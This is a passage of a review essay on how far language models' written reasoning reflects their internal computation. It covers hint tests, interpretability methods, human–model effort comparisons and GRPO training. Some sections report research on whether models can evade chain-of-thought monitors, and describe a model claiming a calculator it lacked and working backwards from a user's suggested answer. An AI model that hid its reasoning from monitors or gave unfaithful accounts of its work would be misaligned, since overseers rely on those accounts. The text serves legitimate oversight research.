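The results also varied between models. Participants were right 37.8% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9% for Qwen3-32B, which is worse than guessing. Levy and colleagues conclude that these models use language very differently from people. Supporting that conclusion would also require testing readers on human writing, because they might find it just as hard to guess what would change if a sentence were deleted from a person's notes and the person were asked to continue. The experiment does show that readers should not trust their impression of which sentences shaped the ones that followed.

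### Tasks that need a trace

The main objection to the hint tests is that using a hint takes almost no reasoning. A model can copy "the answer is A" without writing out any steps, so the hint need not appear in the trace. Anthropic raised this point about its own study, noting that the questions weren't hard enough to require a chain of thought. On harder tasks, a model may have to write down the reasoning it actually uses.

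METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. Some clues were easy to use, while others were hard enough that the model needed a chain of thought. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model used one of the harder clues, its chain of thought almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that it had done so.

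Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They distinguish chain of thought as rationalisation from chain of thought as computation, and argue that the written reasoning is much more useful for oversight when the model needs it to do the task. A harmful plan with many dependent steps would then be harder to hide than a simple bias towards one answer.

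This reply is persuasive for the tasks it covers, and it fits with Lanham and colleagues' finding that traces mattered most where the model did poorly without them. But a trace in which a monitor detects a clue can still be incomplete or misleading in other ways. The reply also doesn't help with harmful behaviour that takes little reasoning, such as favouring one job applicant over another because of a name. And later models may not need a trace for tasks that require one now.

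### How much models can do without a trace

Researchers estimate this limit with a 50% time horizon. They measure how long people take on each task, then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. A horizon of 15 minutes therefore refers to tasks that take people 15 minutes, though the model may answer them in seconds. METR uses the same calculation in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* for models that can reason in writing.

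In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reported results for OpenAI's strongest released model on 37 sets of tasks. Most required a single-token answer, and the others required a longer answer with no reasoning before it. The researchers told the model to give its final answer immediately and confirmed that it produced no hidden reasoning tokens. They had earlier used the same sets of short-answer tasks to estimate a time horizon of 3.0 minutes for GPT-5.5, with an uncertainty range from under a minute to about an hour.

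Astra's horizon was hard to estimate because it scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, and there were few long tasks it might fail. The curve for the short-answer tasks gave 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour, and they consider 15 to 40 minutes most likely. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated about 30 minutes using only mathematics. Based on data up to April 2026, the researchers had expected horizons to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

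The imaginary tasks strongly affect the result. A commenter on the post objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail every task longer than two hours, and preferred to say only that its horizon is probably above 8 minutes. The researchers describe the method as not very principled and call for longer tasks.

Astra's ability also varies too much for one number to describe it well. Among the sets that gave a usable estimate, the horizon ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage from a record of another model's actions. The raw scores depend on fewer assumptions:

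| Accuracy without a chain of thought | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 64% | 89% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

In the chained lookups, each result determines where to look next. Astra completed ten in a row without error. The two models had different prompts, which could account for some of the gap, though the researchers doubt that the prompts matter much.

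Filler now helps as well. When the researchers wrote the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition problem, Astra's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points. As with the rows of dots, the benefit must come from computation at the extra positions. But filler made no difference to the chained lookups, where Astra already had a perfect score, and adding ten numbers lowered its score on one test of strategic reasoning by about 14 points.

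These results mean that the reply about necessity applies to fewer tasks. Anthropic's hint study used GPQA as one of its tests, and Astra can now answer most GPQA questions without a trace. But a task that takes a person a long time does not always require many consecutive steps from a network, so these results do not refute the argument from serial depth.

A model's score without a trace also shows only what it can do when it has to answer immediately. When the model is free to write, it may rely on its written steps even for a problem it could have solved without them, as a person might use paper for a sum they could do in their head. To find out whether it did so in a particular case, researchers have to examine the network's internal numbers as it writes.

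## What the model computes inside while it writes

Developers can read every internal number in a network, but there are a great many of them and they have no labels. A single artificial neuron, one of the units that produce these numbers, often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many numbers that have one recognisable meaning, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 5".

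### Tracing features and changing them

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how Anthropic researchers find features and follow their effects:

1. They train a second network to imitate part of each layer of the original model, using features of which only a few are active at a time.
2. They label a feature by reading texts in which it is active.
3. For one prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others and the next token. This gives an attribution graph, a diagram with arrows that lead from the prompt through the features to the output.
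4. They remove the features that matter little, then suppress or replace some of the others in the original model to see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it used the intermediate step. The graph also had a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model combined a two-step inference with a shortcut.

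### How a model added 36 and 59

The same model answered "36+59=" in a single forward pass, using parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the sum, going from "add something near 57" to "add something near 36 to something near 60", and then to "the sum is near 92". Another path found the last digit, 5, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Together, these results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

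The researchers then asked the model how it got its answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the schoolbook method.

The last-digit path works like a memorised table of one-digit sums, which many people also use. The rough estimate replaces the carry, so the method as a whole differs from column addition. It may be closer to mental arithmetic, in which people sometimes estimate too, but Lindsey and colleagues did not test people.

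The model described carrying the 1 only after it had answered 95, so it did not use that description to reach the answer. The description resembles the after-the-fact explanations that Nisbett and Wilson distrusted. It does not show what the network does when it writes out the columns before answering.

Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but developed its method of adding during training without anyone specifying it. In this case, learning from human text taught the model to describe how people add, but not to add that way itself.

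The last-digit feature was also active in texts with no visible sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model had evidently learned a reusable piece of arithmetic, though not the procedure that schools teach.

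### Faithful, invented and backwards reasoning

Lindsey and colleagues also examined three traces that the model wrote before answering. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph indicated that it did compute the square root of 64, so the trace was faithful at that step.

The other two problems required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot calculate directly. In one trace, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, so the model was probably guessing, but the researchers could not rule out a calculation that their method missed.

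In the third case, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and gotten 4. The model's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so only a cosine of 0.8 would give 4. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or the division made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different final answer, the model wrote a trace that led to that answer instead. In the square-root problem, it reached the correct result whatever the user suggested.

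In the hint tests, researchers infer this kind of backwards reasoning from changes in a model's answers, whereas the researchers here could follow it inside the network. But this is a single artificial example, and they had a good idea of what they were looking for. They also could not explain why the model attended to the user's answer.

### Intermediate steps that the model does not write

Anthropic researchers studied latent reasoning more broadly in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from 2026. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a model's internal numbers are preparing it to write, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

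J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of internal numbers at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's list at the same or a later position. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first list alters the second, and E averages this over many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a layer's numbers by J_ℓ and passing the result to the network's usual output step gives a ranked list of words.

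For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, a swap produced the matching answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

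Opus 4.5 also solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in one pass. As the computation moved up through the layers, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, and finally 49. A person would take these steps in the same order, but the order does not show how the network carries out each step. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method for 36 + 59 shows that a model can do even a single addition quite differently from a person.

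A model can do such calculations while writing about something else. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", though the copied sentence contained no trace of the calculation.

Much of what the model does never appears in the lens. For example, it could break lines of text at the right width without any number appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and replacing those in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement did not affect where the model broke its lines. The researchers compare this with the difference between thoughts people can report and processing they cannot. They are comparing functions and do not claim that the network is built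 like a brain.

From a further experiment, the researchers conclude that writing out steps lets the model put on the page what it would otherwise have to hold internally. They blocked the ten strongest patterns the lens found at each position, over a range of layers. In the strongest version of this test, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions dropped almost to zero. On GSM8K, blocking did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. However, the researchers did not block words the unaltered model was about to write, which may have reduced the harm when it wrote out its steps.

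Anthropic says that blocking these patterns makes the model lose its "higher-order cognitive functions". The results don't support a claim that broad, since the model's scores on MMLU exam questions barely changed.

### Whether the answer comes before the reasoning

A model can select a word well before writing it. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before starting the next line, which ended in "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues inserted a different planned word in 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. A model could similarly write a reasoning trace that leads up to an answer it has already selected.

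Researchers often look for early answers with a probe, a simple formula that predicts something from a model's internal numbers. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes one for yes-or-no questions. It uses the numbers at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", just before the trace begins:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

The two terms on the right are the average numbers for examples that later ended in "yes" and for those that ended in "no". A new example scores highly if its numbers point in the same direction as w. If the scores separate future "yes" answers from future "no" answers, information about the answer was present before the first step. Researchers also alter the numbers and check whether the answer changes, because separation alone does not show that the model used this information.

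Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a probe to predict whether reasoning models would call an external tool. In some cases, the probe predicted the decision with high confidence before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the model's internal numbers towards the opposite decision, its behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often justified the new decision. This is good evidence that some decisions start early, but choosing whether to use a tool may take little reasoning.

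Other experiments found that the answer formed much later. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that could choose not to act. A quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the trace, a probe predicted the model's decision with a score of 0.64 to 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used only text did about as well, at 0.631. The probe's score reached 0.976 only at the end of the trace, when the internal numbers may have reflected what the model had just written.

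*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) used a behavioural test instead of a probe, stopping Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters after each step of a GSM8K problem and asking for the answer. The models' accuracy rose gradually as they completed more steps. In a related test with correct solutions, fewer than 5% of the answers were available after the first step.

### The answer or just the next word

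A probe near the end of a trace may also be detecting the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on problems where a model chooses among several named candidates. Sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B named its answer in the conclusion, their probe identified that answer 18.2% of the time, about as often as guessing would. One token before, it was right 85.7% of the time.

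They then looked at the point just before the model first named a wrong candidate, in cases where it had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe to identify the candidate the model was about to name and another to identify its final answer. The table shows how often each probe was right, with the chance level in brackets. For the logic puzzles, they also included cases where the right answer had already appeared, because there were too few where it had not.

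| Model and task | Next candidate named | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, artificial problems | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, artificial problems | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logic puzzles | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) |

If the researchers had looked only at positions where the next candidate was also the final answer, they could have thought the model had decided on that answer when it was only preparing to write the next word. To check that the probe was sensitive enough, they added a signal for the final answer to the model's internal numbers on the artificial problems, and the probe detected it. The probe might still have missed an answer that the model stored in a different way.

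The result was different for Qwen3-8B on 467 MMLU questions, where the probes identified the final answer much more reliably than the next option the model would mention. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe at once, so they cannot say which change caused the difference.

The experiments suggest that models often settle on an answer early when they can reach it without much work, and later when they need the results of written steps. That agrees with Lanham and colleagues' finding that traces mattered most in algebra. But the experiments differ in too many ways to test this explanation properly.

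### What the tools miss and what they alter

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured a small fraction of the computation. In an 18-layer test model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the imitation network predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. They can add corrections that make the two match exactly on a particular prompt, but the imitation may still compute its answer differently. The graphs also don't show how the model selects which earlier parts of the text to use. The basic version of the Jacobian lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

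*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) found that changing a model to check a finding can introduce another problem. The study used GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. For 111 + 435, the model's trace adds 400, then 30, then 5. The researchers changed the 511 in "511 + 30" to 611 and checked whether the model continued with 641 or the original 541. Across five kinds of step, it followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it gave the original about half the time.

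When the model could continue its trace freely, it usually detected the error. It openly corrected the error in 73% of the 60 traces that the researchers read. In another 10%, it added an odd step that made the error fit, such as rewriting 252 + 175 as 252 + 500 − 325.

The researchers suspected that the altered number changed how the model processed the text. To test this, they recorded the model's attention patterns while it solved unaltered problems, then forced it to use those patterns on altered traces. Attention patterns determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. For the second addition, the share of outputs that followed the altered number rose from 21.1% to 73.3%. With patterns recorded from other altered traces, the share was only 14.7%, so fixing the patterns did not by itself cause the increase.

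This suggests that the model normally relies on the written number but uses it less when the number looks wrong. Tests that edit a trace may therefore underestimate how much the model depends on its steps. The 73.3% figure also reflects the researchers' intervention, which forced the model to attend to text it would otherwise have avoided.

### Comparing models trained on human and machine traces

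None of these studies compares the internals of models trained on human-written steps with those of models trained on model-written steps. The models probed on iGSM problems had learned from a program's solutions, and Claude's training combined human text with several later stages. The workspace study compared a model before and after this later training. Afterwards, concepts related to the assistant's own reactions, such as concern about safety, appeared while the model was still reading the user's message. This shows that the later training changed internal processing, but it does not separate the effect of human-written steps from that of machine-written steps.

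For a direct test, researchers could fine-tune two copies of one model on the same problems, one with human solutions and the other with model-written ones, as Du and colleagues did. They could then give both copies the same new problems and swap the same intermediate values inside each. If the swaps changed the two copies' answers at different layers or in different ways, the source of the steps would have affected the computation as well as the text. The model would also need to learn about as well from the human solutions as from the model-written ones, since otherwise a difference in ability could look like a difference in method.

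## Comparisons of models' effort and errors with people's

Looking inside a network can show how a model solved a problem, but not whether a person would have solved it the same way. People's methods are also hard to observe, so psychologists usually infer them from response times and mistakes. Researchers have therefore begun to give people and models the same problems and compare their effort and errors.

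### Response times and trace length

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (Andrea de Varda and colleagues, 2025) compares how long people spend on a problem with how much a reasoning model writes. The study used seven kinds of problem, from simple arithmetic to ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

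The researchers timed people to the millisecond, but for the models they counted the tokens in the reasoning trace. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they did not time the models because a model's speed depends more on its hardware than on the effort a problem takes. Each token takes one forward pass, so a trace of 600 tokens requires roughly three times as much computation as one of 200. The count is a crude measure, since a repeated phrase adds as much to it as a decisive step of the same length.

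*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compares the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces with people's response times. Within each kind of problem, the correlation averaged 0.57, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times. Across kinds of problem, the correlation was 0.97, but that figure rests on only seven points, one for each kind. Arithmetic took the least effort and the ARC puzzles the most.

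De Varda and colleagues describe this as one way reasoning models think like people, and note that nobody designed them to. They do not claim that the models recreate human intelligence. De Varda told MIT News that the reasoning traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably does not happen in language.

### Allowing for the length of the question

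A long question takes people longer to read and may also lead a model to write more, so people's time and the model's output length could correlate without any similarity in reasoning. Arthur (2026) tested for this in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, using abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of some observations. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the performers later have to pretend that something was part of the act. The solver has to decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. The second explanation counts as correct.

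Each of 120 people answered 40 of the 160 questions. Question length alone correlated at 0.67 with their response times. Arthur removed the effect of length from both response times and trace lengths, then correlated what was left. The resulting correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.33. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model prompted to think step by step, reached 0.20, and its difference from R1 could be due to chance.

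People and models also tended to fail on the same questions. People were right 82.5% of the time on questions that R1 answered correctly, but only 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models were reasoning rather than recalling memorised answers. But some of the questions R1 got wrong may have no clearly better answer. People did about as well on them as someone guessing between two options, and any solver would struggle with an ambiguous question.

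Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, controlled the difficulty directly. He asked 1,854 people and six models which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy. The choice is easy when only one post contains a serious slur. When both contained the same slur, people took 31% longer and the models wrote 51% to 306% more tokens. Davidson paired the posts at random, so this is good evidence that the closeness of the choice itself increased effort in both people and models.

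The correlation between response time and trace length was only 0.15 to 0.19 for individual decisions, but 0.85 to 0.93 when Davidson averaged the decisions for each combination of slurs, because averaging removes differences between individual people and posts. The same effect helps explain why de Varda and colleagues found a much higher correlation across kinds of problem than within them.

### Problems where the match disappears

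In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) found that the number of reasoning tokens DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini used had no consistent relation to how hard people found a choice between made-up words. They used data from two experiments in which Italian speakers judged similarity of meaning. In one, people saw a real word such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism) and chose which of two invented words, "enfi" or "mavinchi", was closer to it in meaning.

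The models' choices also differed from people's. When both options were invented words, the models agreed with individual participants between 49% and 59% of the time, with 50% expected by chance. An older and much simpler program, fastText, agreed with them 66% of the time. It represents a word by its overlapping groups of letters, while a language model receives the word as tokens that may not match the parts an Italian speaker would notice. Participants also disagreed with each other, typically splitting about 71 to 29, so no model could have reached 100% agreement.

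Visual puzzles are another exception. In *MentisOculi* (2026), people spent more time on harder puzzles, but Google's Gemini 3 used no more tokens at difficulty level 5 than at level 3. More than 60% of people's answers were right at level 5, so the puzzles were still solvable. The small maze models described earlier used too many tokens on easy puzzles, often writing until they reached their token limit on empty grids that a person could solve at a glance.

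These exceptions suggest when to expect a match. Longer arithmetic and logic problems require more steps from almost any solver. But the difficulty of a made-up word depends on how a reader takes it in, and a language model may have to do something quite different to solve a puzzle that a person solves by eye.

### Longer attempts that fail

Even when people and models find the same problems hard, they may respond to the difficulty differently. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist Separating Difficulty Registration from Deliberation Allocation* (Wang, 2026) examines the data that de Varda and colleagues released for such differences. The main analysis used 4,091 human attempts at 400 ARC puzzles, along with attempts by several reasoning models.

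Models again tended to write more on the puzzles that took people longer, though the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. Wang then compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, but models' traces were about 26% longer in failed attempts than in successful ones.

Hard puzzles take longer and produce more failures, so failed attempts have to be compared with successful attempts at the same puzzle. In that comparison, people spent less time on failures. Across all attempts, they spent almost the same time on failures as on successes, because the extra time on hard puzzles nearly cancelled out this difference. The shorter failures therefore don't mean that people spend little time on hard problems.

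Records of what people did on screen suggest that some gave up early. In the fastest quarter of failed attempts, people typically made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models' failed traces contained more phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" than their successful traces of similar length.

Wang explains the contrast with a rule for deciding when to stop. Another unit of thinking is worthwhile if

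E[V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) | sₜ] − κ > 0

Here sₜ is the solver's state after t units of thinking, and V(sₜ) is the value of stopping then with the best answer available. E is the average over the possible results of the next unit, and κ is the penalty for using that unit. Two solvers who find a puzzle equally hard may stop at different times if they expect different progress or have different values of κ. For a person, κ includes time and effort. Training that rewards only right answers doesn't penalize extra tokens unless the developer adds a penalty, so a model may keep writing long after a person would have given up.

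The data can't confirm this explanation. They don't identify the participants, so more determined or more able people may have both worked longer and succeeded more often. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so its successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle can't be compared. The models also failed most of the puzzles. QwQ-32B got 380 of 400 wrong. Wang proposes giving the same model randomly chosen token limits on each problem to test whether writing more improves its chance of success.

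The pattern also varies between tasks. It was similar for intuitive questions about everyday situations, although the difference among people could have been due to chance. In a test of relational reasoning, when Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer than unsuccessful ones for both. A joint analysis still found a difference between the groups, but each model had made only five to eight mistakes.

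### How different methods can take longer on the same problems

If a model and people find the same problems harder, that is only weak evidence that they use the same method. Suppose one person adds numbers in columns and another counts up from the larger number, one at a time. In the table, each column and each carry is a step in the column method, and each number counted is a step in the counting method.

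| Sum | Steps in columns | Steps by counting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 23 + 14 | 2 | 14 |
| 478 + 256 | 5 | 256 |
| 4,785 + 2,569 | 7 | 2,569 |

De Varda and colleagues compared the logarithms of their measurements, so ratios mattered rather than absolute differences. On this scale, the numbers of steps for column addition and for counting up have a correlation of 0.99, although the methods have almost nothing in common. To distinguish them, a researcher needs sums that take relatively many steps by one method and few by the other. For example, 499 + 2 takes more steps than 356 + 212 in column addition (5 compared with 3) but far fewer by counting up (2 compared with 212).

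Several scientists made similar objections in letters to *PNAS*, which published the original study. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, argued that de Varda and colleagues had treated a correlation as causal. They changed the reasoning-effort setting of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and found little effect on its accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long traces for sums as easy as 2 + 2. They concluded that trace length might reflect a learned tendency to be wordy. In their replies, de Varda and colleagues defended the match as a real pattern in how people and models distribute effort, but did not claim that the two use the same algorithm.

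Hu and Wang then tested whether the effort setting changes how well the models match people. They gave six kinds of problem to GPT-OSS-120B and a smaller version, GPT-OSS-20B, at low, medium and high effort. The average correlation within each kind barely changed between settings, and the correlation across kinds stayed at 0.89. Hu and Wang conclude that models learn how to distribute effort during training. However, the setting had little effect on how much the models wrote, and almost none in arithmetic. They acknowledge that an unchanged match is uninformative if the traces stay the same length.

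The arithmetic analysis is more useful because it compares particular features of the problems. People are slower when a sum has more numbers, has longer numbers, uses subtraction instead of addition, or requires a carry. The models wrote longer reasoning traces in the harder condition in 47 of 48 comparisons. Most of these comparisons can't distinguish one method from another, since almost any method takes longer with more numbers. The carry result is more specific, because people were reliably slower on sums with a carry when the numbers appeared as digits but not as words, and GPT-OSS-120B's trace lengths followed the same pattern.

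Hu and Wang argue that wordiness alone would not make trace length match human difficulty in such detail. That is reasonable, but a carry could lengthen the text without affecting the computation in the same way. A written explanation of column addition needs extra words for "carry 1", and a model that has learned to write such explanations will include them. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a 1 even though it had added the numbers differently. Trace length can therefore follow human difficulty because the model writes like a person, whatever method it uses to calculate.

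### Weighing evidence and gathering it

In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) compared choices instead of response times. Their game has four buttons that each show red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three blocked in any round, and then names the biased one.

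Suppose a player presses A twice and gets red both times, then presses B and gets green. If A is the biased button, the chance of these results is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405. If B is biased, the chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025, and if C or D is biased, it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Dividing each number by the total for all four buttons, 0.68, gives A a probability of about 60%, C and D about 18% each, and B about 4%, so A is the best guess. Deciding which button to press next is a different skill, because the player has to judge which result would be most informative.

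The researchers measured separately how well players gathered evidence and how well they weighed it. They first kept a player's presses but replaced the final guess with the best one those presses allowed. The improvement showed how much the player had lost by drawing the wrong conclusion. They then compared this improved result with that of a near-optimal program that chose its own presses. The difference showed how much the player had lost by gathering poor evidence.

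People named the right button in about 61% of games, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini. When models wrote longer reasoning, they became much better at drawing conclusions, and some did better than people, but they improved only modestly at choosing buttons to gather evidence. The best models came close to the lower three quarters of participants at gathering evidence, but the top quarter still did much better than any model.

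Guiomar and colleagues used four numbers to describe how each player departed from ideal play. These covered memory, strategy, bias towards certain choices and awareness of blocked buttons. Better conclusions alone would not show that the models had become more humanlike, because people and models could both move towards the correct probabilities by different routes. Written reasoning moved the models' numbers closer to people's, especially those that govern how a player combines evidence and turns it into a choice.

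This is stronger evidence that the models resemble people than similar scores alone would be, because the models also made similar mistakes. But the four numbers summarise behaviour, and different computations could produce the same values. The experiment also varied how much the models reasoned but not what they were trained on, so it can't show whether training on human-written steps caused the change.

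### Where a likeness could come from

The match in effort could come from human text, because people tend to write longer solutions to harder problems and a model that imitates them would do the same. Reinforcement learning could also produce it by favouring traces long enough to reach the right answer. Both may be unnecessary if harder problems require more steps from any solver.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared 14 models on six of the original kinds of problem. The comparison included six Qwen and Llama models both before and after distillation on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces.

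| Models | Average correlation with human response times |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 |
| Six smaller models before distillation | 0.53 |
| Six smaller models after distillation | 0.34 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the match comes from reinforcement learning and that imitation destroys it. They argue that in reinforcement learning a long trace is reinforced only if it helped the model reach a right answer, whereas supervised fine-tuning gives filler the same weight as a crucial step.

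The table only weakly supports the claim about reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 and the smaller models achieved most of R1's match with people without R1's training in long reasoning. On Arthur's abductive problems, too, R1's advantage over V3 could have been due to chance. R1 also differs from the distilled models in size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the training method.

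The drop after distillation is harder to dismiss, because the researchers compared models with their own earlier versions. The models' average accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.0% as the match with people weakened, so a model can get better at these problems while distributing its effort less like people do. Part of the drop may come from a change in measurement, since the researchers counted the whole reply before distillation but only the reasoning afterwards.

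Hu and colleagues explain the drop by saying that the student models write about 2.44 times as much as before, however hard the problem is. This cannot be the full explanation, because multiplying every trace length by 2.44 adds the same amount to the logarithm of each length, which leaves the correlation with response times unchanged. Distillation must also have changed which problems received the longer traces.

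These student models imitated another model's writing, so the experiment provides little evidence about imitating people. A better test would extend the earlier proposal, in which one copy of a model is trained on human solutions and another on model-written ones. Researchers would add a third copy trained only by reinforcement learning and a fourth with no further training, then compare all four with people on new problems, controlling for question length and accuracy. If the copy trained on human solutions matched people best, that would suggest the human solutions caused the similarity. If all four matched people equally well, the cause could be the problems or the human text in pretraining.

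To separate those two, researchers could count the steps a simple program takes on each problem and compare the counts with people's response times. If the program matched people as well as a reasoning model did, the problems alone could explain the match. Any remaining difference between the four copies would be more informative on problems like 499 + 2, where different methods take different amounts of work.

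## How reinforcement learning on final answers changes the writing

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the wording of its examples, because the loss includes every token. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards any text that ends in the right answer, so the wording can change in ways nobody intended.

### How one reward reaches every token

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how DeepSeek trained its reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO:

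1. The model writes a group of traces for one question. DeepSeek used groups of 16.
2. A program gives each trace a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The program compares each reward with the others in the group.
4. Training makes every token in the better traces more probable and every token in the worse ones less probable.

The comparison gives trace i an advantage:

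Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the trace's reward, G is the number of traces in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. The table shows an invented group of four traces for the apple problem.

| Trace | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9." | 1 | +1 |
| "Marmalade. 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9." | 1 | +1 |
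| "23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 8." | 0 | −1 |
| "20 + 6 = 26." | 0 | −1 |

"Marmalade" gets the same upward push as "3 + 6 = 9", because every token in the trace shares one advantage. In other groups, the word will open a failed trace and get pushed down. If it has no effect on the answer, these pushes cancel out on average, and any change in how often the model uses the word is due to chance. A useless word can also spread because it appears near something useful. If a model tends to write "hmm" just before it checks a result, and checking helps, "hmm" becomes more common along with the checking.

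GRPO also penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself, which slows changes in wording. But DeepSeek gave this penalty a small weight and replaced the copy with the latest model every 400 training steps, so the wording could keep changing.

### R1-Zero and the case against human examples

DeepSeek's first model of this kind, R1-Zero, was trained without example traces. Guo and colleagues thought human examples would hold it back, arguing that they are hard to collect at scale, carry people's cognitive biases and stop a model from discovering better, "non-human-like reasoning pathways". They add that human solutions often leave out reflection and checking. This may help explain why training on the human solutions that Du and colleagues collected helped so little.

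Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained. The reward depended only on the final answer and on whether the model put its reasoning between two markers. On AIME 2024, an American competition for high-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, and the traces grew much longer.

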